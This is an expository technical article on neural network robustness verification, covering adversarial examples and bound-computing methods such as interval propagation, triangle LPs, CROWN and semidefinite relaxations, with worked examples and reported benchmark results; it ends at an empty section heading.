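# Incomplete Robustness Verification of Neural Networks, and Matching Robust Training to the Verifier

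## What a robustness verifier proves, and why it works with regions that are too large

Robustness verification uses computation to prove that no small change to an input can change a neural network's answer. It is needed because an image classifier can go from a right answer to a wrong one when the pixels change too slightly for a person to notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Optimization + Abstraction* (Anderson et al., 2019) reproduces the standard illustration, in which a tiny perturbation makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out, because even a small image has far more altered versions than anyone could run through the network. A verifier tries to cover all of them with one proof.

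The fast verifiers compute a region that is certain to contain every output the network can produce, and usually contains others as well. They check this region instead of the exact set of outputs. Their proofs are valid because the region leaves out no real output, but they often fail to prove things that are true. How often they fail depends a great deal on how the network was trained.

### The question as a minimisation

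Most of the work concerns ReLU classifiers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, computes the weighted sums Wx + b, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero. The last layer usually skips the ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

Robustness can be defined mathematically using only the network and a distance. Nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could would probably not need the network. For an image x₀ whose correct class is y, the perturbation radius ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to each input value, so the allowed inputs form a box B around x₀. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the box has 3,072 dimensions. At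 ε = 2/255, a common choice, each colour value may change by at most two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

The margin at an input x is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = f(x)[y] − max over i ≠ y of f(x)[i]

The answer is right when the margin is positive. So the verification problem, which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, put in this form, is to find the sign of

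min over x in B of m(x).

If the minimum is positive, the network is robust at x₀ for that radius. If it is zero or negative, the box contains an input on which some other class ties or wins.

A network from Anderson and colleagues is small enough to verify by hand. It has one input x and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(2x + 1). The score of class 0 is 2h₁ + h₂ + 1 and the score of class 1 is −h₁ + h₂ + 2, so the margin of class 1 over class 0 is 1 − 3h₁. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is 0, so the margin is always 1 and the network is robust. If the interval extends to x = 2, the predicted class changes at x = 4/3 and the margin falls to −2 at x = 2.

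### Why the exact answer is expensive

Without ReLUs, the network would be a single linear function, and the worst case would be easy to find by setting each input value to whichever end of its range lowers the margin. But each ReLU can be on or off, and the network becomes linear only once the state of every ReLU is fixed. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, point out that a solver that simply enumerates the cases may face 2ⁿ of them for n ReLUs. Their solver handled networks with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, because many of the ReLUs did not need to be split into on and off cases.

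Katz and colleagues also stated that the problem is NP-complete, so no efficient general method exists for it unless P = NP. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. It also showed that the problem becomes tractable when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. A ReLU that stays on, or stays off, across the whole box behaves like a linear function and adds no cases, so the difficulty comes from the unstable ReLUs, which can be in either state within the box.

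*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes a construction that shows why exact verification is hard. It uses MaxCut, an NP-hard problem that starts with a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. The task is to colour each point black or white so that as many lines as possible have ends of different colours. The corresponding network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each point i. For each line joining points i and j, it has two neurons, ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) and ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), whose sum is |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The output is the total over all lines. If every input but one is fixed, the output is a convex function of the remaining input, so setting that input to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger output, never lowers the output. The maximum therefore occurs at a corner of the box, where each input is 0 or 1 and represents a colour,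 and the output is the number of lines with differently coloured ends. An algorithm that could quickly find the exact maximum of any ReLU network could therefore solve MaxCut quickly.

According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Adding random noise to every weight does not remove the difficulty. Soltanalian proved, under a standard complexity assumption, that no exact verifier is fast on average over such noise for every starting network.

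These are all worst-case results, and Soltanalian states that they do not predict running times on ordinary trained networks. Measuring those requires running a verifier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report a test of α,β-CROWN, which went on to win the competition. They ran it on six image classifiers, with 10,000 queries for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 queries unsettled, about 5%, and 14.33% on the worst network. The networks' developers had trained them specifically for provable robustness. In practice, then, most queries finish, and NP-hardness shows up in those that take longer than a user would wait.

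### Searching inside the box, or covering every output

There are two cheap ways round the exact minimum, and they err in opposite directions.

An attack searches the box for an input with a margin of zero or less. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the box, computes which small change would reduce the margin most, takes a step in that direction, moves any pixel that has left the box back to its edge, and repeats. If it finds such an input, the network is not robust in the box, and anyone can check this by running the network once on that input. If it finds nothing, there may be no such input, or the search may have got stuck. It is easy to construct problems on which the search gets stuck. SoundnessBench, a set of test problems used by the VNN-COMP organisers, includes some with planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding.

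An over-approximation covers. Write S for the set of outputs the network really produces on the box, and U for the set of outputs in which the correct class wins. Robustness is the statement that S lies inside U. The verifier computes a larger set T, simple enough to handle, that contains S. If T lies inside U, then

S ⊆ T ⊆ U,

and the proof is complete, even though nobody ever found out what S looks like. The direction of the error matters here. A region that missed even one reachable output could lie wholly inside U while the missing output did not, and the "proof" would be false. That is why a sound proof needs a superset, and why a set of points tried by an attack, which is a subset of the box, can never supply one.

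If T instead extends outside U, some point of T is a wrong answer, but that point may be one that no input can reach. This happens with the network in the worked example. For x between −1 and 1, the score of class 0 ranges from 1 to 4 and the score of class 1 from 2 to 5. A verifier that keeps only these two ranges must allow for the pair (4, 2), where class 0 wins, so it cannot certify the network. But the score of class 1 is always exactly one point higher, so (4, 2) never occurs. A verifier that subtracts the formula for class 0 from the formula for class 1 before bounding the result gets a margin of 1 and certifies the network.

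More elaborate regions can fail in the same way, though less often. Anderson and colleagues give a second network, with two inputs, and enclose its outputs in a zonotope, a symmetrical many-sided shape that fits more closely than a box. The correct class has the higher score for every input considered, by at least 0.1, but the zonotope also contains a point where both scores equal 1.2. Replacing the zonotope with two smaller ones excludes that point, and the proof succeeds.

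In terms of the margin, a verifier produces a lower bound L and an attack produces an input x′ in the box, with

L ≤ min over x in B of m(x) ≤ m(x′).

A positive L proves robustness, and a non-positive m(x′) disproves it. If L is zero or negative and m(x′) is positive, the verifier returns "unknown", which gives no information about whether the network is robust.

### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

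A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it correctly decides whether any input is robust. In this field, an incomplete verifier is sound but may return "unknown" for a robust input. Branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one, can make an incomplete verifier complete, but it may take exponential time. A complete verifier with a time limit is therefore incomplete in practice, because it may return "unknown" when time runs out.

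In the competition, a correct result earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150, because a wrong answer is much worse than an inconclusive one. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it, since it only has to produce the input that causes the violation.

These definitions of soundness apply to a method, but the program that implements it can have bugs, and the mathematics usually assumes exact real numbers, while computers round. The reliability of a certificate therefore depends on which software produced it. In the 2026 competition, 8 of 13 tools had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample; the winner had one such result and an early prototype had 955. Ladner and colleagues describe one remedy, a set of 100 networks built from logic puzzles with known solutions, so the right verdict is known before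 any tool runs.

### Three accuracies

Papers seldom report single images. They report shares of a test set, and there are three to keep apart. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a named verifier proves robust. True robust accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that really are robust, whether or not anyone can prove it. Attack accuracy is the share still classified correctly under a named attack. For a sound verifier, and with the same test set and the same radius throughout,

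certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

The left-hand inequality holds because every proved input is robust, and the right-hand one because no attack can succeed on a robust input. Here are invented counts for one network and 100 test images:

| Test | Images that pass |
|---|---|
| Correct without any change | 90 |
| Still correct under a PGD attack | 65 |
| Truly robust | 58 |
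| Proved robust by verifier A | 40 |
| Proved robust by verifier B | 12 |

The third row is normally unknown. Someone with verifier A sees 40 and 65 and knows only that the number of robust images lies between them. Of the 25 undecided images, 18 are robust and 7 have adversarial examples that PGD missed. Someone with verifier B sees 12 and 65, even though the network and its robustness are the same.

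The competition report gives an example of this gap. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, one network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of queries timed out. A wider version has 60.28%, with 14.33% timed out. Counting every timed-out input as robust gives upper limits of 72.62% and 74.61% on their true robust accuracy. The narrower network has the higher certified accuracy, but the possible ranges overlap, so the wider one may well be more robust.

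### From programs to networks

In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a way to prove properties of computer programs using regions that are too large. To show that a variable never overflows, an analyser can track a range of possible values for each variable from line to line and check that no range reaches the limit, instead of running the program on every input. The ranges can be too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, plain interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, because it doesn't record that both terms are the same number. Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, explains that program analysts accept this imprecision because, by Rice's theorem (1953), no fully automatic tool can be both sound and complete for programs in general, and abstract interpretation gives up completeness.

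Verifiers over-approximate ReLU networks for a different reason, which is to save time. Bollig shows that verifying these networks is decidable, so a sound and complete procedure exists, but running it can take too long. Exact solvers such as Reluplex appeared in 2017. In 2018, the tool AI2 applied intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra from program analysis to neural networks, and in the same year machine-learning researchers were computing similar bounds to use in training.

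That last step has no close counterpart in program analysis, where an engineer with a false alarm can refine the analysis or rewrite the offending line. With a network, the engineer can also add the bound to the training objective, since Durand notes that its computation is typically differentiable. Training then adjusts millions of weights to improve that particular bound. A sound proof for one image is still a fact about the network alone, whichever verifier found it. Certified accuracy is harder to interpret because it also depends on which proofs the verifier failed to find, and a failure may come from a weak network, a loose bound, or a network trained to suit a different bound.

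## Computing the over-approximated region: intervals, linear bounds and semidefinite programs

A verifier builds its over-approximation layer by layer. Weighted sums are easy to bound, because a linear function over a box takes its extreme values at corners that are simple to find. Below, a is the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, z = ReLU(a) is its output, and l and u are lower and upper bounds on a over the input box. The ReLU is unstable when l < 0 < u. The methods differ mainly in how they treat unstable ReLUs and in how much they record about which neurons depend on the same inputs.

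A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to tell the methods apart. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The task is to bound the maximum of z₁ + z₂. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduces this example to compare two of the relaxations below.

The exact maximum is 2. If both ReLUs are on, the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. If both are off, the sum is 0. The input (1, 0) reaches 2.

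Suppose the correct class always scores 2.7 and the only other class scores z₁ + z₂. The margin never falls below 0.7, so the network is robust on the whole box. A verifier can prove this robustness only if its upper bound on z₁ + z₂ is below 2.7.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one lower and one upper number for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r, half the distance between its ends. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns these into

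μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The minus signs go because the worst case for a neuron pushes each input in whichever direction hurts, so the radii always add up and never cancel. The new interval runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends.

In the example, the input centres are 0 and the radii are 1. Both weighted sums have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so they lie between −2 and 2, and both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 2. IBP therefore bounds the sum of the outputs by 4. The sum cannot reach 4, because z₁ is 2 only at the input (1, 1) and z₂ is 2 only at (1, −1), but the intervals do not include this information.

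According to Gowal and colleagues, the method takes only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, one for the centres and one for the radii. They also remove one source of looseness with no extra computation, by folding the subtraction of class scores into the last layer's weights and bounding the difference directly, rather than bounding each score separately and then subtracting. This fixed the problem with the one-input network in the previous section, but it doesn't help here because the conflict arises earlier, between the two ReLUs.

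### The triangle and the linear program

On a graph of z against a, an unstable ReLU is a bent line that runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with those three corners, which three inequalities describe:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

A stable ReLU needs no triangle, because z = a if it is always on and z = 0 if it is always off. If we replace every unstable ReLU with its triangle and keep the weighted sums as exact equations, the constraints and the objective are all linear. The problem is then a linear program (LP), and standard solvers find its exact optimum.

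In the example l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper edge of each triangle is z ≤ a/2 + 1. Adding the two edges gives

z₁ + z₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The LP reaches 3 at the input (1, 0), where both weighted sums are 1 and the triangles allow each output to be 1.5. The network's real outputs there are both 1. The LP gives a tighter bound than IBP because x₂ cancels between the two neurons, which requires the verifier to keep each weighted sum as a formula in x₁ and x₂ rather than only its range.

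The verifier needs l and u for a neuron before it can draw that neuron's triangle. It can get them from IBP, which is fast but gives loose bounds, or it can work forward through the layers, solving two smaller LPs for each neuron, one for l and one for u. The second method gives the tightest triangles but may require very many LPs. Even with interval bounds, the LPs of Raghunathan and colleagues took about five minutes per image on a four-core processor, for handwritten-digit networks with at most 500 hidden neurons.

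### One line above and one below

CROWN and DeepPoly avoid the LP solver by keeping only one line above each unstable ReLU and one below it. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. For the lower line, z ≥ sa is valid for any slope s between 0 and 1. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN and chooses s = 1 when u is larger than |l| and s = 0 when it is smaller. This choice minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. A later variant, α-CROWN, optimizes the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound.

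DeepZ uses the same upper line but makes the lower line parallel to it, with slope u/(u − l), so the two lines and the ends of the interval enclose a parallelogram. Across many neurons, these parallelograms combine into a zonotope, the many-sided shape used in the previous section. Researchers arrived at this relaxation several times, and *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) lists CAP, Fast-Lin and Neurify as equivalent to it.

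The bound then comes from back-substitution, which starts at the output and works towards the input:

1. Write the quantity to be bounded as a weighted sum of the last ReLU outputs.
2. For an upper bound, replace each output by its upper line if its coefficient is positive and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative. For a lower bound, swap the two.
3. Replace each a by the weighted sum that defines it, and collect terms. The result is a linear expression in the outputs of the layer before.
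4. Repeat until only the inputs remain.

The last expression has the form A·x + c. Over a box with centre x₀ and perturbation radius ε, its maximum is A·x₀ + c + ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, so no solver is needed. In the example, both coefficients are positive, so CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ all use the two upper lines and obtain x₁ + 2, whose maximum is 3, the same as the LP result.

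For a network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give CROWN's running time as O(m²n³). One pass back through a layer multiplies two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ steps, and the verifier must start a pass from every layer to compute l and u for the ReLUs there. IBP multiplies matrices only by vectors, so its running time grows like mn². CROWN can still be fast enough for a single query. It took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

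Linear bounds also work for activation functions other than ReLU. CROWN requires only a valid lower and upper line for each neuron, and suitable tangents and chords provide these for the S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid.

### The semidefinite program

Raghunathan and colleagues start from a different description of the ReLU. The number z equals ReLU(a) exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z(z − a) = 0.

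The last equation forces z to be either 0 or a, and the two inequalities force it to be the larger of the two. Similarly, an input x lies between lower and upper limits p and q exactly when x² ≤ (p + q)x − pq, which becomes x² ≤ 1 for the range from −1 to 1. The verification problem now contains only linear terms and products of two variables.

The next step is to give each product its own variable. Let v be the list of numbers 1, x₁, x₂, z₁ and z₂, and let P be the 5-by-5 table of their pairwise products. Every condition above is linear in the entries of P, so the only difficult requirement left is that P = vvᵀ. The relaxation replaces this with a weaker condition that it implies, that P is positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every list of numbers w. The result is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that solvers can handle in polynomial time.

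Raghunathan and colleagues explain the relaxation with vectors and angles, but averages give an equivalent description. Any positive semidefinite table with 1 in its top-left corner is the table of average products for some random choice of x₁, x₂, z₁ and z₂. The SDP therefore allows random choices for which the conditions hold on average but may fail in each individual draw.

This makes the bound for the example easy to derive. Write E[·] for the average. Since E[z²] = E[az],

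E[(z − a/2)²] = E[z²] − E[az] + E[a²]/4 = E[a²]/4,

and since the average of a quantity is at most the square root of its average square,

E[z] ≤ E[a]/2 + ½√E[a²].

Write a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂ and add the two bounds:

E[z₁ + z₂] ≤ E[x₁] + ½(√E[a₁²] + √E[a₂²]).

The two averages under the roots add up to at most 4, because a₁² + a₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², which averages at most 4. The two roots therefore add up to at most 2√2. With E[x₁] at most 1, the bound is 1 + √2, about 2.41.

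The SDP also reaches this value when x₁ is fixed at 1 and x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then a₁ is 2 or 0, and the SDP allows z₁ to be a₁/2 + √2/2, which is 1.71 or 0.71. A real ReLU would return 2 or 0, but the SDP's values still satisfy E[z₁²] = E[a₁z₁]. The average of z₁ is 1.21, the average of z₂ is the same by symmetry, and their sum is 2.41.

| Relaxation | Upper bound on z₁ + z₂ | Lower bound on the margin | Proves robustness? |
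|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 2 | 0.7 | yes |
| SDP | 2.41 | 0.29 | yes |
| Triangle LP | 3 | −0.3 | no |
| CROWN, DeepPoly, DeepZ | 3 | −0.3 | no |
| IBP | 4 | −1.3 | no |

The same averages show what the LP leaves out. The LP allows a₁ = 1, z₁ = 1.5, a point on the upper edge of the triangle. An average of real ReLU pairs equals that point only if (2, 2) has weight ¾ and (−2, 0) has weight ¼, and then a₁² averages 4. The LP allows the second neuron the same point at the same time, so the averages of the two squares add up to 8, twice what the inputs permit. The LP has no variables for squares or products, so it cannot link the spread of one neuron's input to the spread of the other's. Once the input is fixed, each neuron can take any value in the vertical slice of its triangle, whatever the other neuron does.

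For deeper networks, Raghunathan and colleagues repeat the construction at each layer, with interval bounds on the intermediate neurons. Without these bounds, the SDP failed to certify more than 90% of the test images. The main drawback is the amount of computation. On the same processor and the same small networks, an LP took five minutes and an SDP took about 25. The number of entries in the table P grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the solving time grows roughly with the cube. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of such methods at about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

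### How large the gap can get

With two neurons, the LP overshoots by 1 and the SDP by 0.41. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this difference grows with the size of the network, at least for random weights. They bounded the sum of the outputs of one layer of m ReLUs with d inputs, each between −1 and 1. Each weight is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two-neuron example uses one of the possible weight matrices for m = d = 2.

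The LP bound is at least md/2. Each neuron's weighted sum has d weights of size 1, so it ranges from −d to d, and at the input 0 the triangle relaxation allows an output of d/2. The LP allows all m neurons to take that value together, although the network's real output at this input is 0.

For the SDP the argument goes through the products. By the ReLU equation, the total average square of the outputs, T, equals the total average of each output times its weighted sum. That total is at most ‖W‖√(dT), where ‖W‖ is the most by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector, because the squares of the d inputs average at most 1 each. So √T is at most ‖W‖√d, and the sum of the outputs is at most √m times that. A random matrix of signs stretches vectors by no more than a constant times √m + √d, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially with m + d. Multiplying out, the SDP bound is at most

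γ(m√d + d√m)

for some constant γ that doesn't depend on the network. When m = d, the LP bound grows like d² and the SDP bound like d^1.5, so the ratio between them grows like √d. The true maximum lies below the SDP bound, so the LP overstates the truth by at least a factor of this order.

This statement applies only to random weights and one particular sum. The LP does not necessarily perform poorly on a trained network, whose weights are not random, and training can change which relaxation suits the network, as the following sections describe.

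### Tighter provably, and tighter on average

Only some comparisons of tightness between these methods hold for every network, so a ranking from IBP as the loosest to the SDP as the tightest is not valid in general.

The triangle LP is never looser than IBP if its intermediate bounds are at least as tight as IBP's, because the triangle lies inside IBP's rectangle and the LP represents the weighted sums exactly. With the same intermediate bounds, the LP is also never looser than CROWN, DeepPoly or DeepZ, since each of their regions contains the triangle.

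Jovanović and colleagues proved that hBox certifies everything that IBP certifies. Like IBP, hBox bounds an unstable ReLU by the constants 0 and u, but it keeps exact formulas for the weighted sums and the stable neurons. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, both neurons in ReLU(x + 3) − ReLU(x + 2) are always on, so the difference is always 1. IBP subtracts the range 1 to 3 from the range 2 to 4 and gets the range −1 to 3, while hBox subtracts x + 2 from x + 3 and gets 1.

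CROWN and IBP have no such order. For example, if the input to a single ReLU lies between l = −1 and u = 1.5, IBP gives a lower bound of 0 on the output, which is exact. DeepZ, with a slope of 0.6, gives −0.6. CROWN gives −1, because it uses the line z ≥ a when u is larger than |l|. This slope is a sensible choice on average, since it leaves an area of 0.5 between the line and the ReLU where a slope of 0 would leave 1.125, but at a = −1 the line is 1 below the ReLU. The three methods therefore rank in the reverse of their usual order on this bound. An implementation can avoid this problem by also running IBP and keeping the tighter bound for each neuron, since both bounds are sound.

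The LP and the SDP cannot be ranked either. For a single ReLU, the triangle is the best possible convex region, and the SDP's region can be slightly larger. Suppose we maximise ReLU(x) − 0.6x over the same range, −1 to 1.5. The exact answer is 0.6, and the LP gives this value because the upper edge of the triangle is z ≤ 0.6(x + 1). In the SDP, the input condition is x² ≤ 0.5x + 1.5. At E[x] = 0.125 it allows E[x²] = 1.5625, whose square root is 1.25, so the output can average (0.125 + 1.25)/2 = 0.6875. Subtracting 0.6 × 0.125 leaves 0.6125, so the SDP's bound is slightly looser than the LP's here.

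Researchers, then, usually use "tightness" to mean a result measured on particular networks. Jovanović and colleagues took one ordinarily trained digit classifier, plotted the share of images that each method certified as the perturbation radius grew, and compared the areas under the curves. The areas were 0.73 for IBP, 1.76 for hBox, 3.00 for DeepZ and 3.36 for CROWN. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the largest radius that each method could certify. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average over 100 images was 0.00134 for Fast-Lin, which uses DeepZ's lines, and 0.00169 for CROWN, a gain of 26% for a little under twice the computing time. Such averages don't guarantee that CROWN will give the better bound for a particular network and image.

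### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

By 2018 there were many fast verifiers built on linear bounds, each a little tighter than the last. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that all of them fit one scheme, in which the verifier encloses each ReLU in a convex region that depends only on that neuron's own a. The triangle is the smallest such region, so no method in the scheme can be tighter than the LP that uses triangles everywhere and the tightest intermediate bounds.

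Some verifiers solve a dual problem, in which every candidate solution yields a valid bound, so the solver can stop at any time. They can take the dual of the LP or of the original problem with its exact ReLUs. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks and many others, the best bound from either dual equals the optimum of the triangle LP, so keeping the exact ReLUs does not improve the best bound.

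They then measured how good that optimum is. Solving an LP for every neuron took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One network was a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on adversarial examples at a radius of 0.1. At that radius, a fast method from the same family as DeepZ gave a certified accuracy of 28.7%, and the optimal LP gave 38.4%. An exact solver with a one-hour limit proved 65.6% of the images robust, so even the best possible single-neuron relaxation failed to certify more than a quarter of the test set that the exact solver could. The gap was much smaller for networks trained against the LP bound.

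A test on ten digit images per network compared the largest radius each method could certify with the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example. For networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the attack radius was between 1.5 and 5 times the certified radius, even with the optimal LP. Some of that gap may come from the attack rather than the verifier.

Salman and colleagues identify three sources of looseness. The relaxation treats the inputs to a layer's ReLUs as if they filled a box, although they are correlated. Errors in the bounds of early layers widen the triangles of later ones. Each unstable neuron also adds its own slack. A method that improves on any of these can get past the barrier, and the SDP does so by capturing correlations between the inputs.

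*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. It treats each neuron as a function of all the inputs to its weighted sum, rather than of the sum alone. "Single-neuron" is therefore a slightly too broad description of the barrier.

### Relaxing several neurons together

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) proposed k-ReLU, which encloses groups of up to k unstable ReLUs in one convex region. In the two-neuron example, the pair (a₁, a₂) fills only the diamond |a₁| + |a₂| ≤ 2 within the square from −2 to 2 given by the intervals, because |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. The smallest convex region around both neurons' inputs and outputs reflects this constraint. A linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex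 hull, so the bound is exactly 2. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) reports that on one network k-ReLU certified 506 regions, while RefineZono, a verifier based on single-neuron relaxation, certified 316.

The convex region around k neurons has many more faces than k triangles, and the number rises quickly with k, so in practice a verifier has to use small groups of neurons.

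Later theoretical work studies what such relaxations could do with unlimited resources. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) considers which functions a relaxation can bound exactly if one may choose the network that computes them. For some convex piecewise-linear functions, no network lets IBP compute exact bounds. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can bound all such functions exactly if there is only one input. A multi-neuron relaxation can do this for every piecewise-linear function of one input, convex or not, with a single layer.

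With two inputs the triangle already fails on something as simple as the larger of two numbers. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, work through the case. For x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, the network computes max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle gives

x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5,

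although the maximum is plainly 1. Here k-ReLU is no better, whatever k is, because there is only one unstable neuron to put in the group. A relaxation that also takes in the stable neuron carrying x₂ can use the fact that ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂, and it gets 1. The SDP, with x₂ passed along unchanged, lands in between at about 1.21.

Mao and colleagues also proved that no relaxation of this kind is exact for all networks. Their counterexample has a first layer whose two outputs, u₁ and u₂, can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair that the first layer can produce. A convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. Considering all the neurons of a layer together does not help, because even the smallest convex region contains the midpoint.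 Scaling up the last layer's weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Considering several layers at once does not help either, unless the relaxation covers the whole network, because one can insert enough identity layers between the two halves.

They call this the universal convex barrier, and they have formalised the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The barrier applies to convex relaxations used alone. Splitting the input region into pieces restores completeness, and Mao and colleagues proved that in the worst case the strongest layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron one, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. They leave efficient algorithms that exploit this to future work.

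### SDP-CROWN

Chiu and colleagues developed a more practical method, SDP-CROWN, which adds a little of the SDP's joint analysis to CROWN without needing the table of products. Its allowed inputs form a ball, in which the squares of all the pixel changes may add up to at most ρ², rather than a box, in which every pixel may change by up to ε. With a ball, if one pixel changes by ρ, the others cannot change at all.

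CROWN gives loose bounds on a ball of inputs because it encloses the ball in a box before drawing the lines around each ReLU. With n inputs, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of CROWN's lines but changes the resulting bound's offset, which moves the bound closer to the network's real output. In the simplest case, one layer of ReLUs with the ball centred at 0, CROWN adds up the neurons' individual slacks, while SDP-CROWN takes the square root of the sum of their squares. This can reduce the slack by a factor of up to √n, and Chiu and colleagues proved that in this case no smaller offset is valid with the same slopes. SDP-CROWN is derived from an SDP but adds only one adjustable number per layer, compared with about n² for a full SDP.

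The two-neuron example shows the effect when a disc of radius 1 replaces the square of inputs. The maximum of z₁ + z₂ is still 2, at (1, 0). Each weighted sum now lies between −√2 and √2, so CROWN's upper lines add up to x₁ + √2, whose maximum is about 2.41. Each line contributes a slack of √2/2. SDP-CROWN combines the two slacks by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, √(½ + ½) = 1. Its bound is therefore x₁ + 1, whose maximum is the exact value, 2.

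Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks on 200 images each. The largest was a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 65,000 neurons, far too many for a full SDP. These are the certified accuracies at ρ = 8/255:

| Method | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN (adds splitting) | 5% | 289 s |
| BICCOS (adds splitting and extra joint constraints) | 6% | 282 s |
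| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |

Accuracy under PGD attack was 72.5%, so at most nine percentage points of robust accuracy remained unproved. The ranking changed on the smallest network, a digit classifier. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds per image, the three verifiers that split cases or add constraints reached 36% to 41% in a few minutes, and a full SDP reached 53% in about 18 minutes. Accuracy under attack was 54%. The full SDP is still the tightest of these methods for small networks when the longer running time is acceptable.

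None of this applies directly to the box-shaped perturbations that most of the field uses. A box needs no wrapping step, so nothing is lost there, and CROWN's family of lines is already essentially the best possible neuron by neuron.

The percentages also depend on how the networks were trained. Chiu and colleagues retrained all nine to have a small Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input, so that the networks would be robust enough for a meaningful comparison. On the large CIFAR-10 network, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 47.5% of the images almost instantly, many times more than α-CROWN certified with a far more elaborate calculation.

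## Certifying a network with a verifier it was not trained against

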